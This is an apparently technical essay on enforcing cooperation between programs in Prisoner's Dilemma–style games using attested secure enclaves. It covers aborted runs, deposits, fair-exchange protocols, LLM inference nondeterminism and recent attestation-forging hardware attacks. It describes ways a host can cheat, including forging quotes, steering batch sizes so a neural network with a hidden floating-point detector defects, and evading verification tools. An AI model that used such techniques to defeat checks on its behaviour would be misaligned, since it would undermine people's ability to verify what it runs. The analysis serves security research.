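| Exit payoff | Least a player can get | Most the other can get |
|---|---|---|
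| 0 or 1 | 1 | 4.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.67 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Above 3 | No agreement | No agreement |

With an exit payoff of 2, a follower therefore does better by exiting than by accepting 1.02 from a greedy leader. The same is true of a player who would get 1.5 in the bargain that gives the other player 4. A moderate exit payoff protects the weaker player, but one above 3 prevents cooperation altogether.

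The formula assumes that Bob can punish only with actions of the base game. If he can call off the game for both players, he can hold Alice to $x$ even when her minimax payoff is higher. Suppose both players get 0 when the game doesn't take place. Alice can't count on getting 1 by defecting, because Bob can call off the game first. The players could then enforce agreements that leave her with less than 1, which Tennenholtz's theorem excludes. But carrying out the threat would leave Bob with 0 instead of the 1 he could get by defecting.

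### Stopping after seeing the result

A host sometimes learns the choice made by the counterpart's program before either move takes effect. In the bargain that pays Alice 1.5 and Bob 4 on average, Alice always cooperates and Bob's program defects half the time. Alice accepts these terms in advance because her exit payoff is only 1. If she then sees that Bob's program has drawn "defect", she can stop the run and get 1 instead of 0. If Bob's exit payoff is also 1, each of them then averages $(3+1)/2 = 2$, which is half of what Bob would have averaged under the bargain.

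If the players can stop after seeing the moves, each player must therefore get at least $x_i$ from every pair of actions that an agreement might produce. With an exit payoff of 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, only mutual cooperation and mutual defection meet this condition.

This also rules out some fair arrangements. Suppose Alice and Bob toss a coin for an indivisible item worth 10, and each gets 1 if either calls off the toss. Both expect 5, so both agree to the toss. Whoever sees that they have lost will call it off if they can.

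A player who aborts a run can also use what they learned from it in the next attempt. *Fairness in an Unfair World* (Choudhuri, Green and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a bidder who is the first to learn that she has lost an auction. She stops the protocol, blames the network, and returns with a bid just above the winning one. Sealed commitments have a similar weakness until both players have opened them.

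When an agreement is deterministic, a host learns nothing new from the output that it could react to. For example, if both players have checked that they are running the clique program, Alice already knows that the output will be "cooperate".

### Stopping after the other player has acted

Bob is most vulnerable just after his own move takes effect. Suppose his payment has reached Alice and her enclave is about to send hers. If her host stops the enclave, she keeps both sums and gets 5 instead of 3, while Bob gets 0. This can happen even if every quote is genuine and her program contains no trick. Bob can foresee the risk, so he won't pay first, and Alice has the same reason not to.

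The deposit that deters open defection also deters aborting a run. If Alice loses at least 2 whenever Bob's move takes effect and hers doesn't, she gains nothing by stopping. The deposit serves the same purpose as Tennenholtz's penalty for faulty programs, but it also applies when a host interferes with a sound program.

Das and colleagues' system uses deposits on Bitcoin, which supports only simple contracts. One operator hosts an enclave for all the players.

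1. The operator pays a deposit to a key that only the enclave holds.
2. The enclave signs a penalty transaction, which would divide the deposit among the players. Bitcoin won't accept it before a fixed deadline.
3. The players check the quote and the penalty transaction, and only then pay in their own stakes.
4. When the contract finishes, the enclave signs a single transaction that pays everyone.
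5. If the operator stops the enclave, the players wait for the deadline and publish the penalty transaction.

All the payouts happen together, so at no point has one player paid and the other not. An operator who stops early loses the deposit, and the players recover their stakes, though they may have to wait until a deadline. For a contract with $m$ rounds, the deadline is $(3 + 2m)$ times the number of blocks needed to publish and confirm a transaction. If that takes eight blocks of ten minutes each, a one-round game has a deadline of nearly seven hours. When nobody cheats, the system is much faster. In Das and colleagues' tests, a match of online poker had a total delay of 45 milliseconds and cost each player around a dollar.

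Deposits work only if the players know how much someone could gain by stopping. Choudhuri and colleagues point out that a player may value exclusive knowledge of a result so highly that no practical penalty would deter them from stopping, and that the result's value may be impossible to estimate.

Some actions allow other remedies. In *Fair Exchange*, Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner survey protocols for swapping electronic items and classify the items by what a trusted third party can do after a failure. The third party can revoke some items, such as a credit card payment, and can produce others itself, for example by decrypting a copy the sender deposited. If Alice stops after Bob has paid, the third party can revoke his payment, which leaves her with only her exit payoff, or release a deposited copy of her payment, which completes the deal without her. But if Bob could revoke his own payment,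 he could cheat Alice after a successful exchange.

Pagnia and colleagues rank compensation below both of these remedies, because the players wanted the items, not a substitute. Compensation also creates a new way to cheat. If Bob receives Alice's deposit whenever he reports that she failed to deliver, he can accept her delivery, deny receiving it, and collect the deposit as well. Such a denial is harder when a ledger records her action.

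### When both sides get the result

Cryptographers have studied aborted runs for decades as a problem of fairness. A computation is fair if either both parties receive its result or neither does. In 1986 Richard Cleve proved that two parties can't even toss a coin fairly without outside help. One of them learns the result first and can stop before the other learns it.

Pass and colleagues examined whether attested processors remove this obstacle. The answer depends on whether the processors have trusted clocks, which let an enclave measure time without relying on its host.

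| Secure processors | Any function | A coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Without trusted clocks | Impossible | Impossible |
| One side has one with a trusted clock | Impossible in general | Possible |
| Both sides have one with a trusted clock | Possible | Possible |

"Possible" in the last row refers to a weaker kind of fairness, in which if a dishonest party gets the result by round $r$, the honest party gets it by round $2r$.

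1. The enclaves agree on a key, exchange their owners' inputs, and each compute the result.
2. Each enclave keeps the result from its owner and promises to release it after $2^\lambda$ rounds, where $\lambda$ is large enough to make this an impossibly long wait.
3. The enclaves send each other acknowledgments. Whenever an enclave receives one, it halves its remaining delay.
4. After $\lambda$ turns, the delays have run out and both owners get the result.

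If Alice stops the exchange, her enclave is at most one halving ahead of Bob's, so she might get the result in an hour and Bob in two. She can't keep it from him, because his enclave already holds it and will release it without another message from her.

The clocks are necessary because without them, no protocol lets two parties exchange signatures on a contract fairly. Suppose one did. Whoever sends the last message gets nothing in return for it, so this party could withhold it and still have the other's signature. By fairness, the other party must then also be able to get a signature without the last message, so the protocol works without it. We can apply the same argument to each earlier message until none are left. The parties would then exchange signatures without communicating, which is impossible.

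If both parties have clocks, the argument fails because the possible wait grows exponentially with the number of removals. If only Alice has a clock, Bob can run the rest of his own program immediately and pretend that the time has passed. This resets the wait at every second removal, so the argument works again.

A coin toss needs only one clock. Suppose Alice has the secure processor.

1. Her enclave sets up an encrypted channel to Bob and tosses a coin.
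2. It sends him the result in round 3, and Alice can't read the message.
3. If nothing arrives by the end of that round, Bob tosses a coin of his own.
4. The enclave shows Alice the result in round 4.

Alice can block the message, but she has to decide before she knows how the coin landed. Bob learns the result one round earlier than she does but can't prevent her enclave from showing it to her. (Pass and colleagues' proof also assumes a trusted public set-up that all parties share.)

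### From a fair result to a fair exchange

A fair computation guarantees that both players learn the result, but it doesn't make them act on it. Suppose two enclaves compute the agreed moves, and both hosts receive the result "both cooperate" at the same time. Alice can still keep her money while Bob pays, for a payoff of 5.

In *Hidden ∆-fairness*, Bayreuther, Berger and colleagues (2024) describe two traders who compare their secret analyses and agree to buy a stock only if their predictions match. The trader who gets the answer first can buy at the better price. If this trader stops the protocol at the right moment, the other may not get the answer until the market has closed.

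The players can narrow the gap by having their enclaves compute signed payments. Suppose each enclave has sole control over its owner's stake. It signs a payment to the other player and sends it to the other enclave, which keeps it hidden until the delay runs out. Each player then receives the other's payment as the result. Alice can no longer recall her payment by stopping her machine, because Bob's enclave already has it. Fair delivery is now also fair execution, except that one payment may arrive later than the other.

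If one party stops early, while the delays are still very long, both stakes stay frozen. Neither enclave can return its owner's money, because that would make the payment it has signed worthless. The delay matters even more for goods that lose value over time, such as Pagnia and colleagues' example of a TV guide for Monday, which is useless on Tuesday.

Bayreuther and colleagues reduce the advantage of stopping by hiding the schedule. The enclaves choose the delays at random and hide them from the hosts. They also choose at random which enclave will be ahead, so a player who stops is first only half the time. In one example, the delays shrink by a factor of four each round and there is a deadline in round 6. A player who is ahead and stops in round 2 meets the deadline while the other misses it. If the player stops in round 1, both miss it, and if the player stops in round 3, both meet it.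 A player who can't see the schedule doesn't know which round to pick.

*Gracefully Degrading Fair Exchange with Security Modules*, by Avoine, Gärtner and colleagues, proves that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a fair exchange if half of the hosts may be dishonest, even when every host has a tamper-proof module. This includes two-player exchanges in which one host may be dishonest. Their protocol therefore hides when the real exchange happens by running a secret, random number of fake rounds first. A host that drops a message during the fake rounds ends the exchange and gets nothing from it. The chance of cheating successfully is inversely proportional to the average length of the protocol, so halving that chance requires twice as many rounds on average.

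Cryptographers want this chance to be tiny, but in a game it only has to be small enough to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose Alice succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise gets her exit payoff $x$. Trying to cheat doesn't pay if

$$5p + (1-p)x \leq 3, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p \leq \frac{3-x}{5-x}.$$

If $x$ is 1, a chance of one half is low enough, but if $x$ is 2, the chance must be at most one third. A few fake rounds may therefore be enough for the running example, as long as Bob refuses to restart after a failed attempt.

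### Clocks and ledgers

Pass and colleagues assumed that Intel's SGX offers a trusted clock, but Trach, Faqeh and colleagues (2021) later wrote that trusted execution environments don't provide a trusted source of time and that an attacker can easily manipulate the system clock. According to *TriHaRd* (2025), recent Intel processors have a counter that runs at a constant rate, but the operating system can change its value. The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, can shift or rescale the value each virtual machine reads. *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (2025) adds that programs on newer versions of SGX can read the counter without going through the operating system, though a malicious hypervisor can still interfere.

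The halving protocol fails completely if a party can run its enclave's clock forward. Alice can abort right after the enclaves have computed the result, when both delays are $2^\lambda$ rounds, and then advance her enclave's clock to get the result at once, while Bob never gets it.

Engineers have tried several substitutes. In Triad, a group of enclaves keeps time together, and an interrupted enclave gets the time from another member or an outside time server. T3E takes the time from a separate security chip instead. The host can delay the chip's messages, so the enclave uses each timestamp only a limited number of times and then waits for a new one. Choosing the limit is difficult because a low one stalls honest programs and a high one gives an attacker room to delay. For the halving protocol, delays matter less than early release. A signed timestamp from an honest outside server would therefore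 work, since Alice can deliver it late but can't obtain it before the server signs it.

Choudhuri and colleagues do without clocks by using a public ledger. Both players have secure processors.

1. Each player chooses a secret token. Together they compute the result in encrypted form, under a key that their enclaves hold.
2. The players send each other their tokens.
3. An enclave decrypts the result only if it receives proof that both tokens are on the ledger.

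If Alice stops after receiving Bob's token, she has to publish both tokens to read the result. Bob can then copy them from the ledger and read it too. If she stops before he sends his token, neither of them can read it. This achieves full fairness without making either side wait longer. But Bayreuther and colleagues report that Paul and Shrivastava, in *Efficient and Fair Multiparty Protocols using Blockchain and Trusted Hardware* (2020), found an attack that breaks the fairness if the joint computation in step 1 doesn't guarantee a correct result.

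### Crashes and deliberate stops

Machines also stop by accident. Pagnia and colleagues point out that when messages can take any length of time, an honest player can't tell a slow network from a counterpart who has quit. The player has to give up at some point, and may give up on someone who was following the protocol. Attestation doesn't help, because a quote shows which program ran but not why it stopped, so a host who deliberately cuts the power leaves the same evidence as an accidental outage.

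In Das and colleagues' system, finding out who aborted the run takes some effort. If a player's message doesn't reach the enclave, either the player never sent it or the operator dropped it. The operator can show that it isn't at fault by posting a challenge on the blockchain, which the player has to answer there before a deadline. If the player answers, the operator passes the message to the enclave and the game continues. If the player doesn't answer, the operator gives the enclave the relevant blocks as proof, and the player loses the stake. The two sides share the transaction fees, so neither can make the other pay for needless challenges without also paying. Two players who host their own enclaves could settle such a dispute the same way.

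The challenge shows who failed to answer, but not whether they meant to. Forfeiture of the deposit therefore can't depend on motive, which is a reason to keep the deposit small. Suppose Alice's machine fails after Bob has cooperated. With a deposit of 2, she ends up with 3, the same as if everything had gone well, so an honest player loses nothing from an accidental failure. With a deposit of 10, she ends up with −5, and a 1% chance of failure lowers her expected payoff by 0.08. If the failure happens before Bob's move takes effect, she should get her deposit back.

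Bob bears the rest of the risk. With a 1% chance that Alice's machine fails after he has paid, his expected payoff is 2.97, or 2.99 if he receives her deposit of 2. Either is far better than the 1 he gets from mutual defection. A grace period would reduce his losses further by giving her machine time to recover, provided that restarting doesn't give her a new random draw.

Over many games, deliberate stops may be distinguishable from power cuts because they happen mostly before bad results, while a power cut is as likely before a good result as before a bad one. A single stopped game can't show this pattern. The enclaves can make the motive irrelevant by hiding the result from both hosts until the moves have taken effect. A host who stops the game before then can't choose which results to avoid and gets only the exit payoff.

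## Nondeterministic execution

A program that nobody stops may still choose a different move the next time it runs. Some of this variation is deliberate, and the theory allows for it. Cooper and colleagues, for example, treat random numbers as one of a program's inputs. If $r$ stands for the random numbers and $x$ for the other inputs, a program $\pi$ chooses the action

$$a = \pi(x, r),$$

and anyone who runs it again with the same $x$ and $r$ gets the same action. On real hardware, the action can also depend on a third argument:

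$$a = \pi(x, r, s).$$

Here $s$ is everything about the execution that the program and its inputs don't determine, such as which of two threads finished first. The theory has no $s$, and a quote doesn't contain it. A program can write $x$ and $r$ into its signed output, but it usually can't observe $s$. A quote therefore shows which program produced a move, but not that the program would produce the same move again.

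Nondeterminism doesn't affect a clique program that compares two hashes in a single thread, because comparing whole numbers always gives the same result. But a program's move can vary between runs if it depends on parallel threads, floating-point arithmetic, a language model or a clock.

### Where the variation comes from

Computers store most decimal numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. The order in which a computer adds numbers can therefore change the total. Computing $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding in the first step, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 102 different totals from adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders.

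Thread timing is one reason the order can change. If a hundred cores each add a number to a shared total as soon as they are ready, the order depends on which core finishes first. The host decides when threads run, even inside an enclave. *Game of Threads* describes an attack on asynchronous machine learning training, where several threads update a model without waiting for each other. The attacker can bias the model towards a chosen label only by controlling when the threads run.

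Thinking Machines Lab found that thread timing causes almost none of the variation in language models when they are answering requests, though many people blame it. The same matrix multiplication, run 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), gave identical results every time. The main cause is batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the software picks the fastest way to divide up the arithmetic for a batch of that size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. To add four numbers for a single request, the GPU may split the work between two processors and compute $(a+b)+(c+d)$. With four requests, there is enough work for both processors without splitting rows, so each adds up whole rows, as $((a+b)+c)+d$. The answer to one user's request can then depend on how many other people are using the server.

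These differences are tiny, but a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding error can change which one the model picks, and the texts diverge from there. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, a setting at which the model always picks the most likely token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of GPUs also change the answers, and that the effect is strongest in models that reason at length before answering.

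### How often identical requests get different answers

A program that delegates its move to a language model needs a stable decision more than stable wording. Suzuki (2026) measured the stability of both in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*. The task was to judge whether medical device documents met a requirement and answer "satisfied", "not satisfied" or "cannot determine". Suzuki sent 70 prompts to 14 commercial deployments, five times on each of two days, and requested temperature 0 wherever the provider accepted it.

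Every deployment gave differing outputs for at least one prompt, and 12 of the 14 changed at least one decision. Within a day, the chance that two runs of the same prompt led to different decisions ranged from 0 to 13.7% across deployments. Turning down the models' reasoning made decisions less stable in seven of the eight deployments that allowed it. For GPT-6 Luna, the number of prompts with unstable decisions rose from 14 to 42. Gemini 3.8 Flash never changed a decision within a day but changed one or two overnight, so a test on a single day would have missed these changes.

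The instability is spread unevenly across prompts, which the averages don't show. In the worst deployment, all the changes came from 18 of the 70 prompts. On those borderline cases, two runs disagreed about half the time, which is close to what random choice between two answers would produce.

Reproducibility also varied with who ran the model in other measurements. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found distinct outputs in about 24% of repeated runs for GPT-4o mini at temperature 0, and in 9% for a small open model. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), a hosted model with a fixed random seed reproduced none of four repeated calls, while a server the researchers controlled reproduced all 34. Four calls is a small sample, and the provider may have ignored the seed.

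In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) compared two honest runs token by token, with the same seed and the same preceding text. More than 98% of the tokens matched. If each token had an independent 2% chance of differing, a 100-token answer would match 13% of the time and a one-token answer 98% of the time. Players who let a model choose the move should therefore ask it for a single word, without a long chain of reasoning first.

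### What deterministic inference costs

Batch-invariant software removes the effect of batching by adding the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 answers about Feynman in Thinking Machines Lab's test were identical. But it is slower, because it can't choose the fastest method for each batch. In another test, with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the normal software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after some tuning.

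The slowdown can be greater on busy servers. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server handling 11 requests, only one of which needed a deterministic answer. The whole batch had to use the slower method, and throughput fell by 56%. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74% with batch-invariant software. Their system keeps the fast methods and fixes the batch size instead. It reads each prompt separately, then generates text in batches of exactly 256, filling empty places with dummy requests. This gave 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant software. The system suits busy servers because when only one request is active, most of the computation goes to dummy requests.

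A player in a program game may need only one answer, so throughput hardly matters. The enclave can process the player's request alone, with a batch size set in the measured code. When Suzuki ran an open model with batch-invariant software on one GPU, all 700 outputs were identical. Under heavier load, the method took 18% longer. Without the method, the same load changed the output for 58 of 70 prompts and the decision for 5.

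This determinism holds only for a fixed configuration. Zhao and colleagues promise identical output for the same weights, settings, hardware and software, regardless of what other requests are running. When Suzuki moved the work to a different type of GPU, 30 of 650 decisions changed even though the prompts were identical. Changing one scheduling setting also brought back some variation under load, even with the batch-invariant software. If Alice and Bob want to reproduce each other's runs, their quotes have to cover the type of GPU and the server's settings as well as the code and the weights.

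### Limits measured in seconds

A limit of a million steps ends a simulation at the same point on every machine, but programmers often set limits in seconds. Suppose both players submit a program that simulates the other player's program for up to ten seconds, copies the move it finds, and defects if it finds none. Alice's host freezes her enclave for ten seconds just after the simulation starts. When the enclave resumes, its time is up and it defects. Bob's enclave simulates her program on his machine without interruption and cooperates. Alice gets 5 and Bob gets 0, although the measurements match and both programs ran as written.

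Enclaves have no defence against being slowed down. *TriHaRd* notes that on Intel's SGX, the operating system can interrupt an enclave at any time. *Triad* (2023) adds that an enclave cannot tell how much real time has passed when it regains control. Newer designs protect the clock, but an accurate clock doesn't help an enclave that really has been delayed. Intel's security specification for Linux on its TDX chips puts denial of service out of scope because the host fully controls the resources that the protected machine receives.

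If the program counts steps instead, a slow host can only delay the result or give up and get its exit payoff. A program waiting for a message has no steps to count, so it does need a time limit. If that limit expires before any move has taken effect, the program should end the game without a move. If it defected, Alice could again choose the move by delaying a message.

### How much error the clique program tolerates

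Suppose now that some variation remains, for instance because a language model carries out the clique program's instructions, and that each program's action flips with probability $e$. Two matching programs both mean to cooperate, and each does so with probability $1-e$. Each player's average payoff is

$$3(1-e)^2 + 5e(1-e) + e^2 = 3 - e - e^2.$$

A deviator can submit "always defect" in ordinary code, which makes no errors. The clique program means to punish this but cooperates by mistake with probability $e$, so the deviator gets

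$$5e + (1-e) = 1 + 4e.$$

Cooperation is stable as long as the first payoff is at least as large as the second:

$$e^2 + 5e - 2 \leq 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad e \leq \frac{\sqrt{33} - 5}{2} \approx 0.37.$$

This leaves a lot of room for error. In Suzuki's worst deployment, two runs disagree 13.7% of the time. If there are only two possible decisions, a single run then departs from the usual decision at most 13.7% of the time on average. At that error rate, cooperators average 2.84 and a deviator averages 1.55. But cooperation depends on the error rate $e$ for the actual decision, which can be higher than the average. If that decision is borderline, $e$ is close to one half and cooperation collapses.

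The players can test the decision by running it repeatedly before they submit anything. Suzuki points out that five identical runs rule out only error rates above 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. Five runs are therefore too few to show that the rate is below 37%, but seven identical runs are enough if they represent the conditions of the real run.

The limit on $e$ is much lower for one-sided bargains. It falls to 0.2 in the bargain where Alice always cooperates and Bob cooperates half the time, because her average of 1.5 is close to what she could get by deviating. For the greedy leader who leaves the follower 1.02, the limit is about 0.012. Errors weaken the punishment for refusing, and even without errors the follower would lose only 0.02 by refusing. A folk theorem for error-prone programs therefore has to exclude the payoffs nearest the minimax.

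### Errors that add up in simulations

The program that simulates its counterpart and copies the result is much more sensitive, because each simulation can contain another one. Let the program cooperate unconditionally with probability $\varepsilon = 0.05$, and let each simulation independently misreport the counterpart's move with probability $m$. If two copies play each other and each cooperates at rate $c$, then

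$$c = \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-m)c + m(1-c)\big].$$

The bracket contains the two ways to see cooperation, a correct report of a cooperator and a false report of a defector. Solving for $c$ gives

$$c = \frac{\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)m}{1 - (1-\varepsilon)(1-2m)}.$$

With $m = 0$ this is 1, so the programs always cooperate. With $m = 0.01$ it is $0.0595/0.069$, or about 86%. An error rate of 1% lowers the probability of cooperation by almost 14 percentage points because a chain contains 19 simulations on average, and an error in any of them changes the real move unless a second error cancels it.

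| Chance of unconditional cooperation | Misreports per simulation | Cooperation rate | Average payoff | Payoff from switching to "always cooperate" | Payoff from switching to "always defect" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 100% | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.20 |
| 5% | 0.1% | 98% | 2.98 | 3.00 | 1.20 |
| 5% | 1% | 86% | 2.84 | 2.97 | 1.24 |
| 5% | 5% | 67% | 2.57 | 2.86 | 1.39 |
| 30% | 1% | 98% | 2.98 | 2.98 | 2.23 |

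Defecting is still a bad idea in every row, but a player can now gain by cooperating unconditionally. With $m = 0.01$, doing so raises Alice's average from 2.84 to 2.97, because her program no longer punishes Bob for defections that never happened. Two error-prone copies are therefore only an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than about 0.13 by switching programs. Alice's switch doesn't hurt Bob, but once she has made it, his best reply is to defect every time.

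Shorter chains help. If the program cooperates unconditionally 30% of the time, a chain has only 2.3 simulations on average, cooperation returns to 98%, and the gain from switching almost disappears. The drawback is that a defector now gets 2.23. The players might instead run each simulation three times and use the majority result, which would reduce the error per step from 1% to about 0.03%. But the simulations would then branch, as they do with three players, and would usually never end.

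Errors are a further problem for the multiplayer programs that Cooper and colleagues designed, because these programs respond to a whole history of simulated moves. If a policy defects forever after a single defection, one mistaken defection permanently ends its cooperation. With two players, an average of 19 simulated rounds and a 1% chance of error in each simulated move, the history is free of errors only 73% of the time.

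These programs also punish any counterpart that reads private random numbers, but a program can get private randomness without reading any by racing two threads and basing its move on which finishes first. To prevent this, the players have to exclude threads, clocks and anything else that makes an execution vary. Cooper and colleagues' folk theorem therefore needs programs that are deterministic apart from the random numbers its setup provides.

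### Proofs that cover every execution

If a counterpart's execution can vary, a proof that it will cooperate must cover every possible execution. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that existing tools are far from doing this for neural networks. The tools prove facts about an ideal network that computes with exact numbers, but the network people run rounds its numbers, in an order that depends on the machine.

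The gap is easy to exploit. Szász and colleagues add a small detector to a network, which computes a sum such as

$$\underbrace{1 + 1 + \dots + 1}_{512} + 2^{24} - 2^{24}.$$

In 32-bit arithmetic, the result is 512 if the computer adds from left to right. If it starts with the first $2^{24}$, every 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. The network can behave well in one case and badly in the other. One of their networks, which reads handwritten digits, was right 98.11% of the time when a GPU processed ten images at once, but only 0.11% of the time when the same GPU, with the same software, processed them one by one.

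They then tried ten set-ups of well-known verification tools. All ten missed the hardest of these detectors and another that reacts to the precision of the arithmetic. The hardest detector didn't go off in any environment they tried, but a sound tool has to cover every order that could occur, and they suspect that finding the worst order is computationally intractable in general. If the execution is deterministic and the tool follows its order and rounding exactly, one of the standard methods gives valid proofs.

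Even rare errors can destroy cooperation between two proof-seeking programs. The argument that they cooperate depends on proving the step "if there is a proof that this program cooperates, then it cooperates". Suppose the proof system accounts for a 0.001 probability that any execution goes wrong. The program might then find the proof and defect anyway, so the step is false and a sound system can't prove it. Both programs defect, and the payoff drops from 3 to about 1.

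The programs can avoid this by looking for a proof of the weaker statement that the counterpart cooperates with probability at least $1-e$. If the system can assume that errors happen with probability at most $e$, the step is true again and the argument works. If $e$ is exactly the error rate, the players get at least $3 - e - e^2$, as with the clique program. If the true error rate is lower, a player can defect on purpose often enough to make up the difference, gaining at most $2e$. So proofs can work without determinism, but they need a bound on error that holds for every execution and that the proof system can use, which measurements from a sample of runs can't supply.

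### Errors the host can steer

The limits calculated so far assume that errors happen by chance, but in an enclave, Alice's host controls the scheduling, the load and sometimes the batch size. Alice could submit a network that, like the one that read digits, responds differently depending on the batch, so that it cooperates in batches of ten and defects when it runs alone. The hash of its weights is the same in both cases. She may not need to tamper with the network if its decision is borderline and she knows the input. She can then try different batches on another machine until one makes it defect, and use that batch in the real run. Batching makes this easy because the same batch on the same hardware gives the same result.

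Suppose each host can force a defection in a share $f$ of games, and there are no other errors. If only Alice does so, she averages $3 + 2f$ and Bob averages $3 - 3f$. If both do, each averages $3 - f - f^2$. As long as $f$ is below 1, this is still more than the 1 they would get by submitting "always defect", so the clique program remains an equilibrium, but with lower payoffs. At $f = 0.37$, each player gets about 2.49. If the hosts can force a defection in every game, they can always deviate undetected, and only mutual defection is left.

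Bob could check Alice's runs afterwards. Karvonen and colleagues developed a test that compares a model's output with what a trusted copy would have produced from the same seed, allowing for harmless rounding differences. The test needs a few hundred tokens to reliably detect that a provider has replaced the model with a heavily compressed version. A single move is too short for this test, and if the change of batch only changed the outcome of a close decision, the difference looks like ordinary noise.

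The clique program needs only a bound on error that holds even when the host is trying to cause errors. Simulate-and-copy programs need a much tighter bound, roughly the loss of cooperation the players can accept divided by the average number of simulations. Cooper and colleagues' programs need full determinism, and proof-based programs need either determinism or a guaranteed bound. The players can easily make the hash comparison and move output deterministic by writing them as single-threaded code that uses whole numbers and counts steps. If a language model's judgment decides the move, they must also fix its batch size, hardware and settings.

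## Forged attestations

The sections so far mostly assumed that a valid quote means the program it describes really ran. That is certain on Tennenholtz's shared computer, but between two machines it depends on the manufacturer's signing keys staying secret and on the processor being secure against its owner, who may be Alice.

Alice can forge a quote on an ordinary computer if she has extracted a signing key from a processor. She can also get a genuine processor to sign the wrong measurement. In both cases Bob's enclave receives a valid quote for the clique program while Alice's machine runs "always defect". Bob can't protect himself by reading the source code more carefully, because Alice is running a different program.

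If Alice can read her enclave's memory, she can copy the private key that signs its moves and sign a different move herself, without needing a false quote. This also defeats the method of giving an enclave sole control of a payment key.

### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, traces the weakness to a change in how Intel encrypts memory. The early SGX chips for personal computers had stronger memory encryption, but it covered at most 512 megabytes. To cover up to a terabyte, the server versions use a simpler scheme in which the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone who watches the memory traffic can therefore recognise repeated values. The server designs also don't check that memory is up to date,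 so the processor may accept an old value as current.

WireTap, disclosed in September 2025, exploited this on Intel servers with older memory. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, WireTap's developers needed less than 45 minutes to get a key that could sign false SGX quotes. They used a forged quote to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that runs private contracts in enclaves, and received the secret seed that its members share. Battering RAM, another attack from that autumn, alters memory traffic instead of only observing it. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it can compromise remote attestation and plant backdoors in protected programs.

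A month later, Chuang and colleagues extended the listening attack to current servers. They extracted keys from Intel machines that were fully updated and counted as fully trusted. SGX and TDX attestation both rely on the same Intel-signed enclave, so a key from it is enough to forge quotes for either system. They also passed off another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own, and ran work on an unprotected graphics processor while the attestation still verified. On AMD's newest server chips, they extracted a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine.

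In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built an interposer that drops some writes to memory. They used it to replace the measurement of their own virtual machine on Intel's TDX with that of a trusted program. The processor then signed a valid report for the wrong program. An attacker who falsifies the measurement of their own machine is in the same position as Alice.

The Mior attack, also from 2026, needs no interposer. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that a team at ETH Zurich interfered with AMD's SEV-SNP during startup, then copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one. In a related test, the team read and changed a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. The team tested only one AMD Zen 5 processor but considers the two previous generations potentially vulnerable.

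| Attack | Systems | What the attacker must control | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX | Physical access | Under $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Brief physical access | $50 |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, Nvidia by way of Intel | Physical access and the operating system | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP (false quotes shown on TDX) | One brief visit, then the server's software | $159 |
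| Mior | AMD SEV-SNP | The hypervisor and the start-up firmware | A graphics card or similar device |

These prices cover the special equipment but not the server, the skilled labor or the research. They are still far below the $170,000 that Chuang and colleagues cite from earlier work for such a set-up. *DDRop*'s developers have also published their designs, so others don't have to repeat the research.

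### What the hardware promises

The manufacturers responded very differently to the physical attacks than to Mior. AMD replied to *TEE.fail* in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), which states that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel likewise left its position on such attacks unchanged in its own *TEE.fail* (2025). Intel has indicated that it can't fix the memory encryption of existing processors with a microcode update (an update to a chip's internal instructions), so Chuang and colleagues expect the problem to last for the foreseeable future.

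Mior is among the attacks AMD says it protects against, since AMD assumes that an attacker may control the hypervisor and the start-up firmware. AMD therefore issued a fix, with new security firmware dated August 12, 2026. But it planned to give server makers the complete platform firmware only in December, and customers then have to get the update from their server maker.

The manufacturers have a reasonable case. Keysight (2025), which sells electronic test equipment, notes that the threat models for this technology have always excluded physical attacks. Server chips normally sit in locked data centres, and a customer may mainly want protection from hacked software or a remote administrator. An enclave that stops those attacks is useful even if it can't stop someone with a circuit board. The weaker encryption was also one of the compromises that allowed enclaves to protect far more memory,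 which was a real benefit.

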